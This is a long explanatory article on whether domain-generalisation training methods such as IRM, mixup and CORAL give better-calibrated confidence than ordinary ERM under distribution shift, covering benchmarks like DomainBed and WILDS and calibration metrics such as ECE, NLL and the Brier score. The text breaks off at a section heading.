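# Does training for domain generalisation improve uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution inputs?

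## The question and the ideas it needs

In machine learning, domain generalisation (DG) means training a classifier on data from several sources so that it works on data from a source not used in training. In a standard example from medicine, a team trains a classifier on microscope images from three hospitals to tell tumour tissue from normal tissue, and a fourth hospital installs it. The fourth hospital stains its slides a little differently and scans them on another machine. The classifier may make more mistakes on these images, and its confidence may not drop to match. DG methods are designed to improve accuracy on images like these. Whether they also make the stated confidence more trustworthy is a separate question, and it matters to a pathologist who uses that confidence to decide which slides to look at again.

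Suppose the classifier is right on 92% of images at the first three hospitals, with an average confidence of 92%, but right on only 80% at the fourth. If its average confidence at the fourth hospital also drops to about 80%, the pathologist can see that it has become less accurate. If its average confidence is still 92%, it makes just as many mistakes, but the pathologist can't tell from its confidence that accuracy has dropped.

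Accuracy can also stay about the same while the probabilities shift. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, studied foundation models, which are large networks trained once on huge image collections for others to reuse. According to the summary in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), rescanning the same slides on another device barely changed how well the models ranked positive cases above negative ones, but shifted their probabilities. A laboratory that kept the same probability cut-off after buying a new scanner would then catch a different share of the true cases.

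### Domains, confidence and calibration

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. Some papers say "environment" instead. Researchers train the model on the source domains and test it on an unseen target domain. In domain generalisation (DG), the developer has no data from the target domain, not even unlabelled images. The baseline for every DG method is ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the images from all the source domains, ignores where each came from, and minimises the average loss.

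For a problem with $K$ classes, the network turns each image into $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

A classifier's confidence is the largest of the probabilities that softmax computes from its logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. Softmax ensures that the probabilities are positive and sum to one, but it doesn't ensure that predictions made with confidence 0.67 are correct about two-thirds of the time.

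This agreement is called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, a share $p$ of the predictions made at that level is correct. For example, of 100 predictions made at 0.8, 80 should be correct. If only 65 are correct, the classifier is overconfident, and if 95 are correct, it is underconfident.

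Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were mostly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They offer an explanation but don't claim that it is causal. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true class. A large network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower this loss by pushing its probabilities closer to one. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same test images rose.

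In the definition, "a share $p$ of the predictions" means a share over some population. This matters a great deal for DG, because a classifier calibrated on one population may be badly miscalibrated on another. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give a hospital example in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. Suppose a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to a group of patients in each of two hospitals, and 85% of the group are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. If the two groups are the same size, the classifier is perfectly calibrated at 0.9 on the pooled data but miscalibrated in each hospital. Wald and colleagues treat a gap like this as a sign that the classifier relies on spurious features, meaning features whose relation to the label changes from domain to domain, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

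### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for a miscalibrated classifier leaves the trained network alone. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

The developer runs the trained network on labelled images not used in training and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL. Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example above, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51 and $T = 0.5$ raises it to 0.87. As $T$ grows, the probability of every class approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1.

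This works well under the right conditions. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Guo and colleagues used this single number to reduce the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature increases the classifier's uncertainty on each input without changing the order of the classes, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class. A single temperature can't make a classifier more cautious on blurred slides and less cautious on sharp ones, because changing it shifts the uncertainty on every input in the same direction. With a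 small calibration set, the classifier may happen to make no mistakes, and the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which makes the classifier completely certain of every prediction.

The main difficulty for DG is that Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. The team with three hospitals has no labels from the fourth, so it has to fit $T$ at the hospitals it knows and hope that the same value works at the new one. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested how often it does on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images from five hospitals that share one definition of tumour. Koyun trained simple classifiers on top of eight foundation models at one hospital and tested them at another, for all 20 ordered pairs. A temperature fitted at the training hospital made ECE at the new hospital worse in 16% of cases. That is a decent result, but these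 classifiers already transferred well. In a second set of transfers, where the meaning of the labels changed along with the images and the classifiers mostly failed, the source temperature made calibration worse in 61% of cases.

### Two kinds of out-of-distribution input

Papers use "out-of-distribution" for two kinds of input, and a classifier should behave differently on each. A shifted-domain input looks unfamiliar but belongs to one of the classifier's classes. For example, a lymph-node image from the fourth hospital still shows either tumour or normal tissue, so one of the classifier's answers is correct. An unseen-class input, such as an image of some other condition, belongs to none of the classes, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

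On shifted-domain inputs, the user wants calibrated confidence, which falls as far as accuracy does and no further. A classifier that is still right 90% of the time at the new hospital should still report about 90% confidence. On unseen-class inputs, the user wants the classifier to refuse to answer, or at least to report confidence low enough for a threshold to catch the image and send it to a person. Ordinary calibration is impossible on these inputs. Every answer is wrong, so confidence should be zero, but the largest of $K$ softmax probabilities cannot go below $1/K$, or one half with two classes. Researchers therefore ask whether confidence is lower on these inputs than on familiar ones.

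Good performance on one kind of input is weak evidence of good performance on the other. A method that flattens all its probabilities will look good on unseen classes, but it may make well-calibrated predictions badly calibrated. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports an example. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and tested them on pictures of house numbers. Temperature scaling produced the most uncertain predictions on the house numbers, which is the desired result. But other methods tended to be better calibrated on distorted photographs of the ten known classes.

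### How calibration decays under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data, and later work still builds on it. They used handwritten digits, photographs, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online advertising. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, to the photographs at five intensities each, giving 80 shifted versions of every test set. In the advertising data, they replaced a growing share of category values at random. The methods included an ordinary network, temperature scaling, ensembles (several networks trained from different random starts, with their predictions averaged), dropout (repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off) and approximate Bayesian training.

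For every method, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell as the shift grew. Good calibration on familiar test data did not usually carry over to shifted data. This was clearest for temperature scaling, whose ECE was low on undistorted and mildly distorted photographs but climbed steeply as the distortion got stronger. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) than no correction. Ensembles performed best under shift nearly everywhere except on the handwritten digits, where approximate Bayesian training did better. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

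This comparison is background to the question of DG, because its shifts were mostly artificial and it included no DG method. It shows that confidence becomes less reliable under shift, but not whether training on several domains would help. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) instead used real shifts in eight image tasks, half of them medical tasks with changes of scanner, staining and patient population. Classifiers built on foundation models were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. But on several datasets, the methods that improved calibration under shift made it worse on source data, so anyone who reports a gain on the target should report the source result too.

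The decay persists in newer models. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a large vision-language model to estimate the probability that a robot succeeded at a task. The model's input is the written instruction and ten video frames of the attempt, plus final frames from any other cameras.

| Test set | Episodes | Balanced accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot set-up it had trained on | 268 | 95.2% | 0.032 |
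| Labs and robots outside its robot training | 459 | 78.2% | 0.148 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, dropped by 17 points, and ECE more than quadrupled. These errors remained after Chen had applied the standard correction, temperature scaling, with $T = 0.9$ fitted on validation data. Varied training data alone did not prevent them either. Chen trained on 52,598 episodes pooled from many sources, much as in ERM, with an added penalty that kept the model close to its starting point on some of them. However, the figure for new domains rests on only eight domains, one of which supplies 218 of the 459 episodes. On a third test set, 135 clearly labelled clips from public robot datasets, ECE was just 0.027, so calibration is not always poor on a new source of data.

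Chen and Koyun both found errors that differ from the usual pattern, in which confidence stays high while accuracy falls. Chen found that the model's probability of success was often too low on the unseen domains. Temperature scaling cannot remove this bias towards "failure", because with two classes a temperature moves every probability towards one half or away from it, and never moves them all upwards. Koyun found underconfidence. The fitted temperature was below one in 252 of 288 settings before any change of hospital or dataset, probably because strong regularisation had kept the classifiers' logits small. Across the hospital pairs, average ECE varied about twice as much between the hospitals where the classifiers were used as between those where they were trained, which is a problem for a developer who controls only the training side.

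Two DG methods come up most often as possible remedies. The first, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every source domain. The probabilities of such a classifier would match the observed frequencies in each of the three hospitals, so they might also match in the fourth. However, Wald and colleagues point out that IRMv1, the approximation people use in practice, does not capture all the invariances this argument needs. Matching in three hospitals may also not be enough to ensure a match in the fourth.

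Mixup trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and of their labels, so the network often learns from targets below 100%. This might reduce overconfidence, since Roschewitz and colleagues halved ECE under shift on two datasets by combining softened labels with a penalty on confident predictions. But softer targets may also lower confidence that was not too high, which would make an underconfident classifier, like most of Koyun's, even more underconfident.

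## Choosing a benchmark

A team that wants to know whether IRM or mixup gives more trustworthy confidence than ERM has to train all three under the same conditions. Otherwise it may credit IRM with an improvement that came from a better pre-trained network, or from trying fifty settings for IRM and one for ERM. A DG benchmark has to fix the domains, which of them is the unseen target, and how widely each method may search for hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. The team has to pick one model from that search without seeing the target, and different rules for picking give different winners. Every method also has to start from the same pre-trained network and be trained several times, because a single run can do well by luck.

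### How DomainBed works

Earlier papers on domain generalisation used different datasets, networks and model selection rules, so nobody could compare their results fairly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) therefore built DomainBed, a software testbed that keeps all three the same across methods, and introduced it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

DomainBed has seven datasets. Two of them, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST, consist of altered images of handwritten digits. In Colored MNIST, the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. The other five datasets contain photographs or drawings. PACS, for example, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

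DomainBed uses each domain in turn as the target. On PACS, for example, it trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons to test on sketches. It splits every domain 80/20, uses the larger parts for training and final testing, and keeps the smaller parts for choosing hyperparameters. For each algorithm and target, it draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and trains a network with each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the entire study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and splits, so their error bars include random variation from the hyperparameter search as well as from training. This comes to 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 networks for one algorithm on PACS, before the extra ones that one of the selection rules needs, and the full study trained 58,000.

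On the five datasets without digits, every method starts from the same ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every method also uses the same random crops, flips and colour changes during training.

DomainBed then picks one of the 20 networks by one of three rules. Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on the held-back 20% of the source domains, which makes sense if the target resembles the sources. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each source domain in turn, trains on the rest, and averages the accuracy on the held-out domains. It then trains a new network on all the sources with the best setting. With three source domains, each setting requires three extra networks, and the rule assumes that the target is drawn from the same population of domains as the sources. The third rule, the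 oracle, uses labelled images from the target itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow it one evaluation per setting, at the end of training, and say that it isn't a valid way to benchmark.

Papers also use "leave-one-domain-out" for the testing scheme, in which the held-out domain is the target. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each source domain in turn and never uses the target.

### ERM against thirteen rivals

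The published study compares fourteen algorithms, counting ERM. Besides IRM and mixup (in a version that mixes images from different domains), two others recur in work on calibration. CORAL pushes the features of different domains towards the same mean and covariance. GroupDRO gives more weight in training to the domains with the largest errors. These are their accuracies on the target, in percent, under training-domain validation:

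| Dataset | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | Mixup | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 77.4 ± 0.6 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 47.9 ± 0.8 | 47.6 ± 1.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 33.3 ± 0.2 | 39.2 ± 0.1 | 41.5 ± 0.1 |
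| Average of all seven datasets | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 67.5 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no other method beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one point on average, and that none of the improvements was statistically significant. They recommend ERM as a safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average.

The one-point figure depends somewhat on the choice of datasets and validation method. It includes the two digit datasets, on which these five methods are nearly tied. Over the other five, CORAL leads ERM by 1.3 points. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL leads by 1.8 points over all seven (65.0 against 63.2), which contradicts the claim as worded. But nearly two-thirds of that lead comes from Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, where results vary a lot between repeats. The averages can also make a method look too weak. IRM trails ERM by 1.2 points, but 1.0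 of those points comes from its poor result on DomainNet.

The error bars are standard errors over three repeats, which makes the results look more precise than they are. With three repeats, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors to each side. For ERM on Terra Incognita, the interval runs from roughly 38% to 54%, which contains every method's result in the table. A calibration study with three repeats will have the same problem.

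To explain why so many methods perform about as well as ERM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of them can turn into ERM, for instance when the hyperparameter search sets a penalty weight close to zero. If the search picks an IRM model with a tiny penalty weight, that model's calibration is mostly evidence about ERM, so a study of uncertainty should report the selected penalty weights.

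### Stronger baselines and later reruns

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In DomainBed, replacing an 18-layer ResNet with the 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) keeps ERM's loss but improves the rest of the training procedure. It trains until accuracy on held-back source images stops rising, then retrains on all the source images. It also starts from a better pre-trained network, trains the new final layer alone before updating the rest, and averages the network's weights over training.

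Over the five datasets without digits, ERM averaged 64.2%, CORAL 64.5%, mixup 63.4% and ERM++ 68.9%. The CORAL and mixup figures are identical to DomainBed's, so neither method got the better starting network or the longer training that ERM++ had. The comparison shows that the old baseline was weak, but it doesn't rule out that CORAL would improve a strong one. Some evidence on that comes from DiWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks and raised the older ERM by 3.8 points but ERM++ by only 0.4.

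Two parts of ERM++ matter for confidence estimates. The first is weight averaging, which works somewhat like an ensemble, and ensembles were the most reliable method under shift in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. If a DG method that includes weight averaging is better calibrated, the averaging may be the reason, so the fair baseline is ERM with averaging. The second is the final retraining, which trains on the held-back source images. Anyone who wants to fit a temperature to an ERM++ model has to keep some of those images out of the retraining, which makes the training set slightly smaller.

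In papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly agree that ERM is hard to beat with a new training objective alone. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) treats ensembles and weight averaging as the methods that do beat ERM, but they require training many networks (18 in that paper's experiments).

The individual figures are much less stable. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a rerun of ERM that scored 67.1% on OfficeHome, close to the published 66.5%, but 49.0% on Terra Incognita, where the published figure was 46.1%. The rerun of IB-ERM, which penalises how much information the features carry, scored 50.3% on Terra Incognita, about six points below the published 56.4%, and that drop is larger than nearly any gain that DG papers report.

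Even the ranking of methods can differ between papers. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies of 59.8% for ERM and 58.1% for CORAL over four datasets with a ResNet-50. On the same datasets, DomainBed reported 59.8% for ERM and 61.0% for CORAL. In the 2026 table, ERM on a small vision transformer, a newer type of image network, reaches 61.9%, matching the best ResNet-50 result. A calibration study should therefore run the baselines itself instead of copying them from an earlier table.

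In the largest recent test, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and sensor data. They describe the gains of specialised methods over ERM as marginal. That description fits their sentiment analysis task, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%. It fits less well on machine faults, where the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. No method was best on every task, and one that did very well on kitchen videos came last on machine faults. "ERM is as good as anything" is a fair summary of results on DomainBed's image datasets under DomainBed's rules, but I expect exceptions elsewhere.

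### What changes between domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their datasets were the right ones, because someone who needs to classify cartoons can label a few cartoons. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

WILDS (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, each with a fixed division into training, validation and test data. Its version of the lymph-node dataset Camelyon17 uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for validation and a fifth for testing. Other WILDS datasets test models on images from wildlife cameras in new places or on satellite images from later years. WILDS also covers subpopulation shift, in which the training data contain every group but in different proportions from the test data. A model can then do well on average and badly on a small group, so the usual score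 is accuracy on the worst group. SubpopBench is a separate suite devoted to this type of shift.

| Dataset | Domains | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet | Photographs and several kinds of drawing or artwork | Style |
| VLCS | Four photograph collections | How each collection's makers chose their pictures |
| Terra Incognita | Four wildlife camera sites | Location |
| NICO++ | Photographs with six backgrounds or conditions, such as grass, water and dim light | Background |
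| Rotated MNIST | Digits at six angles | Rotation |
| Colored MNIST | Digits with different relations between colour and label | Spurious correlation |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Five hospitals | Hospital |
| iWildCam (WILDS) | Many wildlife cameras | Location |
| FMoW (WILDS) | Satellite images by year and world region | Time, and subpopulation by region |
| CivilComments (WILDS) | Online comments that mention different demographic groups | Subpopulation |

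Camelyon17 is the closest match for the pathologist at the fourth hospital, but its standard version has only one test hospital. Calibration varied so much between target hospitals in Koyun's tests that a result from one may not hold at another. Using each of the five hospitals in turn as the target, as DomainBed does with its domains, would better show how much results vary. DomainBed's style datasets already allow this rotation, but a shift from photographs to sketches is far bigger than a change of scanner.

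### Pre-training that has already covered the target

A target domain isn't really unseen if the network was pre-trained on very similar images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* by comparing two ways of using a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning updates the whole network on the source domains. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so it depends much more on what the network learned from ImageNet. If accuracy on the target domain comes from training on the source domains, fine-tuning should give clearly higher accuracy than linear probing.

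It often didn't. On OfficeHome, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS the result depended on the target:

| Held-out PACS domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |

ImageNet consists of photographs, and the advantage of fine-tuning grows as the target looks less like a photograph. Yu and colleagues also measured the distance between ImageNet and several domains, and in most cases linear probing did relatively better on the closer ones.

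The effect still appears in new work. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports 95.1% accuracy for ERM and 95.2% for IRM with photographs as the PACS target, and attributes the tie to the photographs' similarity to ImageNet. When both methods are so close to the ceiling, comparing their confidence on photographs can't show much either. It's better to report each PACS target separately, because an average over the four mixes this uninformative case with the sketches, where performance depends mostly on the source data.

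Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or starting from a self-supervised network, which learned from images without class labels. With one such network, MoCo-v2, fine-tuning outperformed linear probing on OfficeHome (57.3% to 43.4%), as expected if the source domains matter. But accuracy after fine-tuning was eight points lower than with the usual starting network. A hospital would use the best pre-trained network it could get, and would care about that network's calibration. The self-supervised network is therefore good for testing whether a DG method has any effect, while the best available network is good for testing whether the method is worth using. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, raise the same worry about networks pre-trained on images from across the web, since it is unclear whether recent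 gains come from better DG methods or just from better pre-training. With data that broad, it is also much harder to find a style that the network wasn't trained on.

Target information can also leak in through the hyperparameters. A researcher who knows roughly which settings work on a target such as sketches can narrow the search in advance, even while following DomainBed's rules. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each trained model on several targets, since settings tuned to one are less likely to suit them all. On three NICO++ domains, choosing hyperparameters with target data raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each target had its own settings, and by 0.72 points when all three shared the same settings.

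### When source and target accuracy rise together

Invariance training is meant to help when a model relies on spurious features. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, cows usually stand on grass in the training pictures and camels on sand, so a model may learn that any animal on grass is a cow. Using the background this way raises accuracy on the source domain but lowers it on a target domain with cows on beaches.

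On many popular benchmarks, plotting the target accuracy of many models of varying quality against their source accuracy gives points close to a rising line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If spurious features did serious harm, some models with high source accuracy should do badly on the target. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. A spurious feature such as a grass background predicts the label as well in the target as in the source, so a method that ignores it loses accuracy. ERM then often performs best, as it did in DomainBed.

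If they are right, the many results in which invariance training only ties with ERM are weak evidence against it. The same goes for calibration. On a benchmark where the relations between features and labels hardly change, IRM has nothing to fix, so even if it is calibrated no better than ERM there, it might still help where those relations do change.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* presents a method for searching the target images for groups on which higher source accuracy does not go with higher target accuracy, and it found such groups in widely used benchmarks. Some of these datasets therefore contain harmful shifts that the average over all target images hides. Before using a dataset to judge invariance training, it seems sensible to plot source against target accuracy for a range of ERM models, first on the whole target set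 and then on whatever subgroups the labels allow.

### What to log to compare uncertainty

DomainBed's published tables and the evaluation of ERM++ report only accuracy. Dong and colleagues also tested how well their models' confidence can be used to detect mistakes and inputs from unseen classes. They report that some methods raised accuracy but made confidence less reliable for these purposes.

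Tables of accuracies don't include confidence, so a calibration study normally has to retrain the models. To spare others from retraining, researchers should save the logits for every image in the source validation sets and the target, along with each image's true label, domain and identifier. They should also save the hyperparameters, random seed, selection rule and training step of the chosen checkpoint. Others can then use the logits and true labels to compute confidence, ECE and NLL, or to fit a temperature. The identifiers let them compare two methods on the same images. The domain labels matter because pooling domains can hide calibration errors, as in Wald and colleagues' two hospitals.

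A benchmark needs to save logits, not just finished scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, ran five algorithms, including ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL, on three DomainBed datasets. They saved 51 checkpoints in each of 540 runs and computed NLL and two calibration errors from the logits, separately for each domain. This is much closer to what we need to answer the question. But their main calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy and groups predictions with soft boundaries, so it isn't comparable with the usual ECE. One of their side experiments uses the ordinary absolute gap, and they keep the two sets of results separate. With the logits, a reader could compute either version for every run.

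Logits take little storage for most of these datasets. At four bytes per number, one model's logits for all of PACS take about 0.3 megabytes. DomainNet has 586,575 images and 345 classes, so its logits take about 800 megabytes per model. For DomainNet, it makes sense to keep logits only for the models that each selection rule picks, plus the random seeds and settings needed to retrain the others.

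## Measuring the quality of uncertainty estimates

A team that has saved the logits and labels can compute almost any measure of uncertainty. Lane (2025) counts 82 metrics for calibration alone in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. A few are enough to compare DG methods, provided they measure different properties. Some metrics measure whether the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Others measure whether confidence is higher on correct predictions than on wrong ones. A classifier can score perfectly on the first kind and no better than chance on the second.

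### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose three classifiers each label 100 images from an unseen domain and get 60 right. Classifier A reports a confidence of 0.90 on every image, and B reports 0.60 on every image. C reports 0.95 on 50 images and gets 45 of them right. It reports 0.60 on the other 50 and gets 15 right.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Brier score on correctness | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.196 |
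| NLL on correctness | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| AUROC for failure ranking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy after deferring half the images | 60% | 60% | 90% |

B is perfectly calibrated, but it's useless for deciding which images to send to a pathologist, because it gives every image the same confidence. A pathologist who rechecks 50 of B's images has to pick them at random and will find 20 of the 40 mistakes on average. C is overconfident in both of its groups, but rechecking the 50 images it is less confident about would catch 35 of the 40 mistakes.

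### Calibration errors

To compute ECE, a team sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. The usual choice is 15 bins of equal width. C's predictions are split evenly between two bins, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.30, so its ECE is 0.175.

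ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. A doctor may also care about the second or third most likely disease, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out. Class-wise calibration error measures whether the probabilities for each class are right, including the classes that the model didn't predict. If a model gives 100 images a 0.2 probability of showing a guitar, about 20 of them should show one. Nixon and colleagues compute it separately for each of the $K$ classes and average the results:

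$$\mathrm{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b,k) - \mathrm{conf}(b,k)\bigr|$$

In this formula, $n_{bk}$ is the number of images whose predicted probability for class $k$ falls in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b,k)$ is the share of those images that belong to class $k$, and $\mathrm{conf}(b,k)$ is their average probability for class $k$.

Bins of equal width cause trouble when most predictions are very confident, because nearly all of them end up in one or two bins. Adaptive calibration error instead uses $R$ ranges that each hold the same number of predictions:

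$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(r,k) - \mathrm{conf}(r,k)\bigr|$$

Both class-wise measures can understate the error when there are many classes. DomainNet has 345, so almost all of the probabilities for an image are close to zero and nearly correct, and including them in the average masks errors in the few larger probabilities. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

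The strictest definition covers all the probabilities at once. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) states it as $P(Y = k \mid \mathbf{p}) = p_k$ for every class $k$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the full list of probabilities that the classifier gives. Among all images with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, 70% should belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 10% to the third. Few images share the same list, so this is hard to check with bins. *V-ECE* (2026) instead trains a second classifier on the first one's probabilities to estimate what they should have been.

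### Scores for the probabilities as a whole

NLL and the Brier score measure how good the probabilities are overall. If $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that the classifier gives class $k$ for image $i$, and $y_i$ is the true class, then

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[y_i = k] - p_{i,k}\bigr)^2$$

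where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a classifier gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

The Brier score and NLL differ in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. The Brier score of a single prediction can't exceed 2, but NLL has no upper limit. If a model gives an image's true class a probability of 0.5, the NLL is 0.69. At a probability of 0.001 it is 6.9, and a few such images can dominate the average. In the checkpoint experiments of Liu and colleagues, one difference in average NLL was sensitive to a single run out of 540, an IRM run on OfficeHome.

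For the three classifiers above, the table applies both scores to a simpler yes-or-no event, whether the prediction is correct, with confidence as its stated probability. In this case the Brier score splits exactly into two parts, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out. Put all predictions with the same confidence $c_g$ into one group $g$, and let $a_g$ be the accuracy in that group:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}(c_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,a_g(1 - a_g)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

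The calibration term is zero when confidence equals accuracy in every group. The refinement term is small when the predictions in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so it measures how well the classifier separates its correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

| | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.046 | 0.15 | 0.196 |

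Recalibration can remove the calibration term, but it can't separate predictions that have the same confidence. If a developer replaced C's 0.95 with 0.90 and its 0.60 with 0.30, C would be perfectly calibrated and its Brier score would fall to 0.15. (A confidence of 0.30 is only possible with four or more classes.) B has a single confidence value, and no replacement for it brings the score below 0.24. C is therefore the better classifier to start from, even though B has the lower ECE. If a DG method lowers only the calibration term, a well-chosen temperature might have done as much for ERM. An improvement in refinement usually has to come from the training.

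Refinement equals the overall uncertainty about correctness minus resolution, as in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026). At 60% accuracy, the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Resolution is the variance of accuracy between the groups, which is 0.09 for C and zero for A and B. Older work called refinement "sharpness" and sometimes "resolution", according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). Bröcker extended the split to forecasts with more than two classes and to other strictly proper scores in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), so NLL also has a calibration part and a refinement part.

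### Ranking failures and deferring cases

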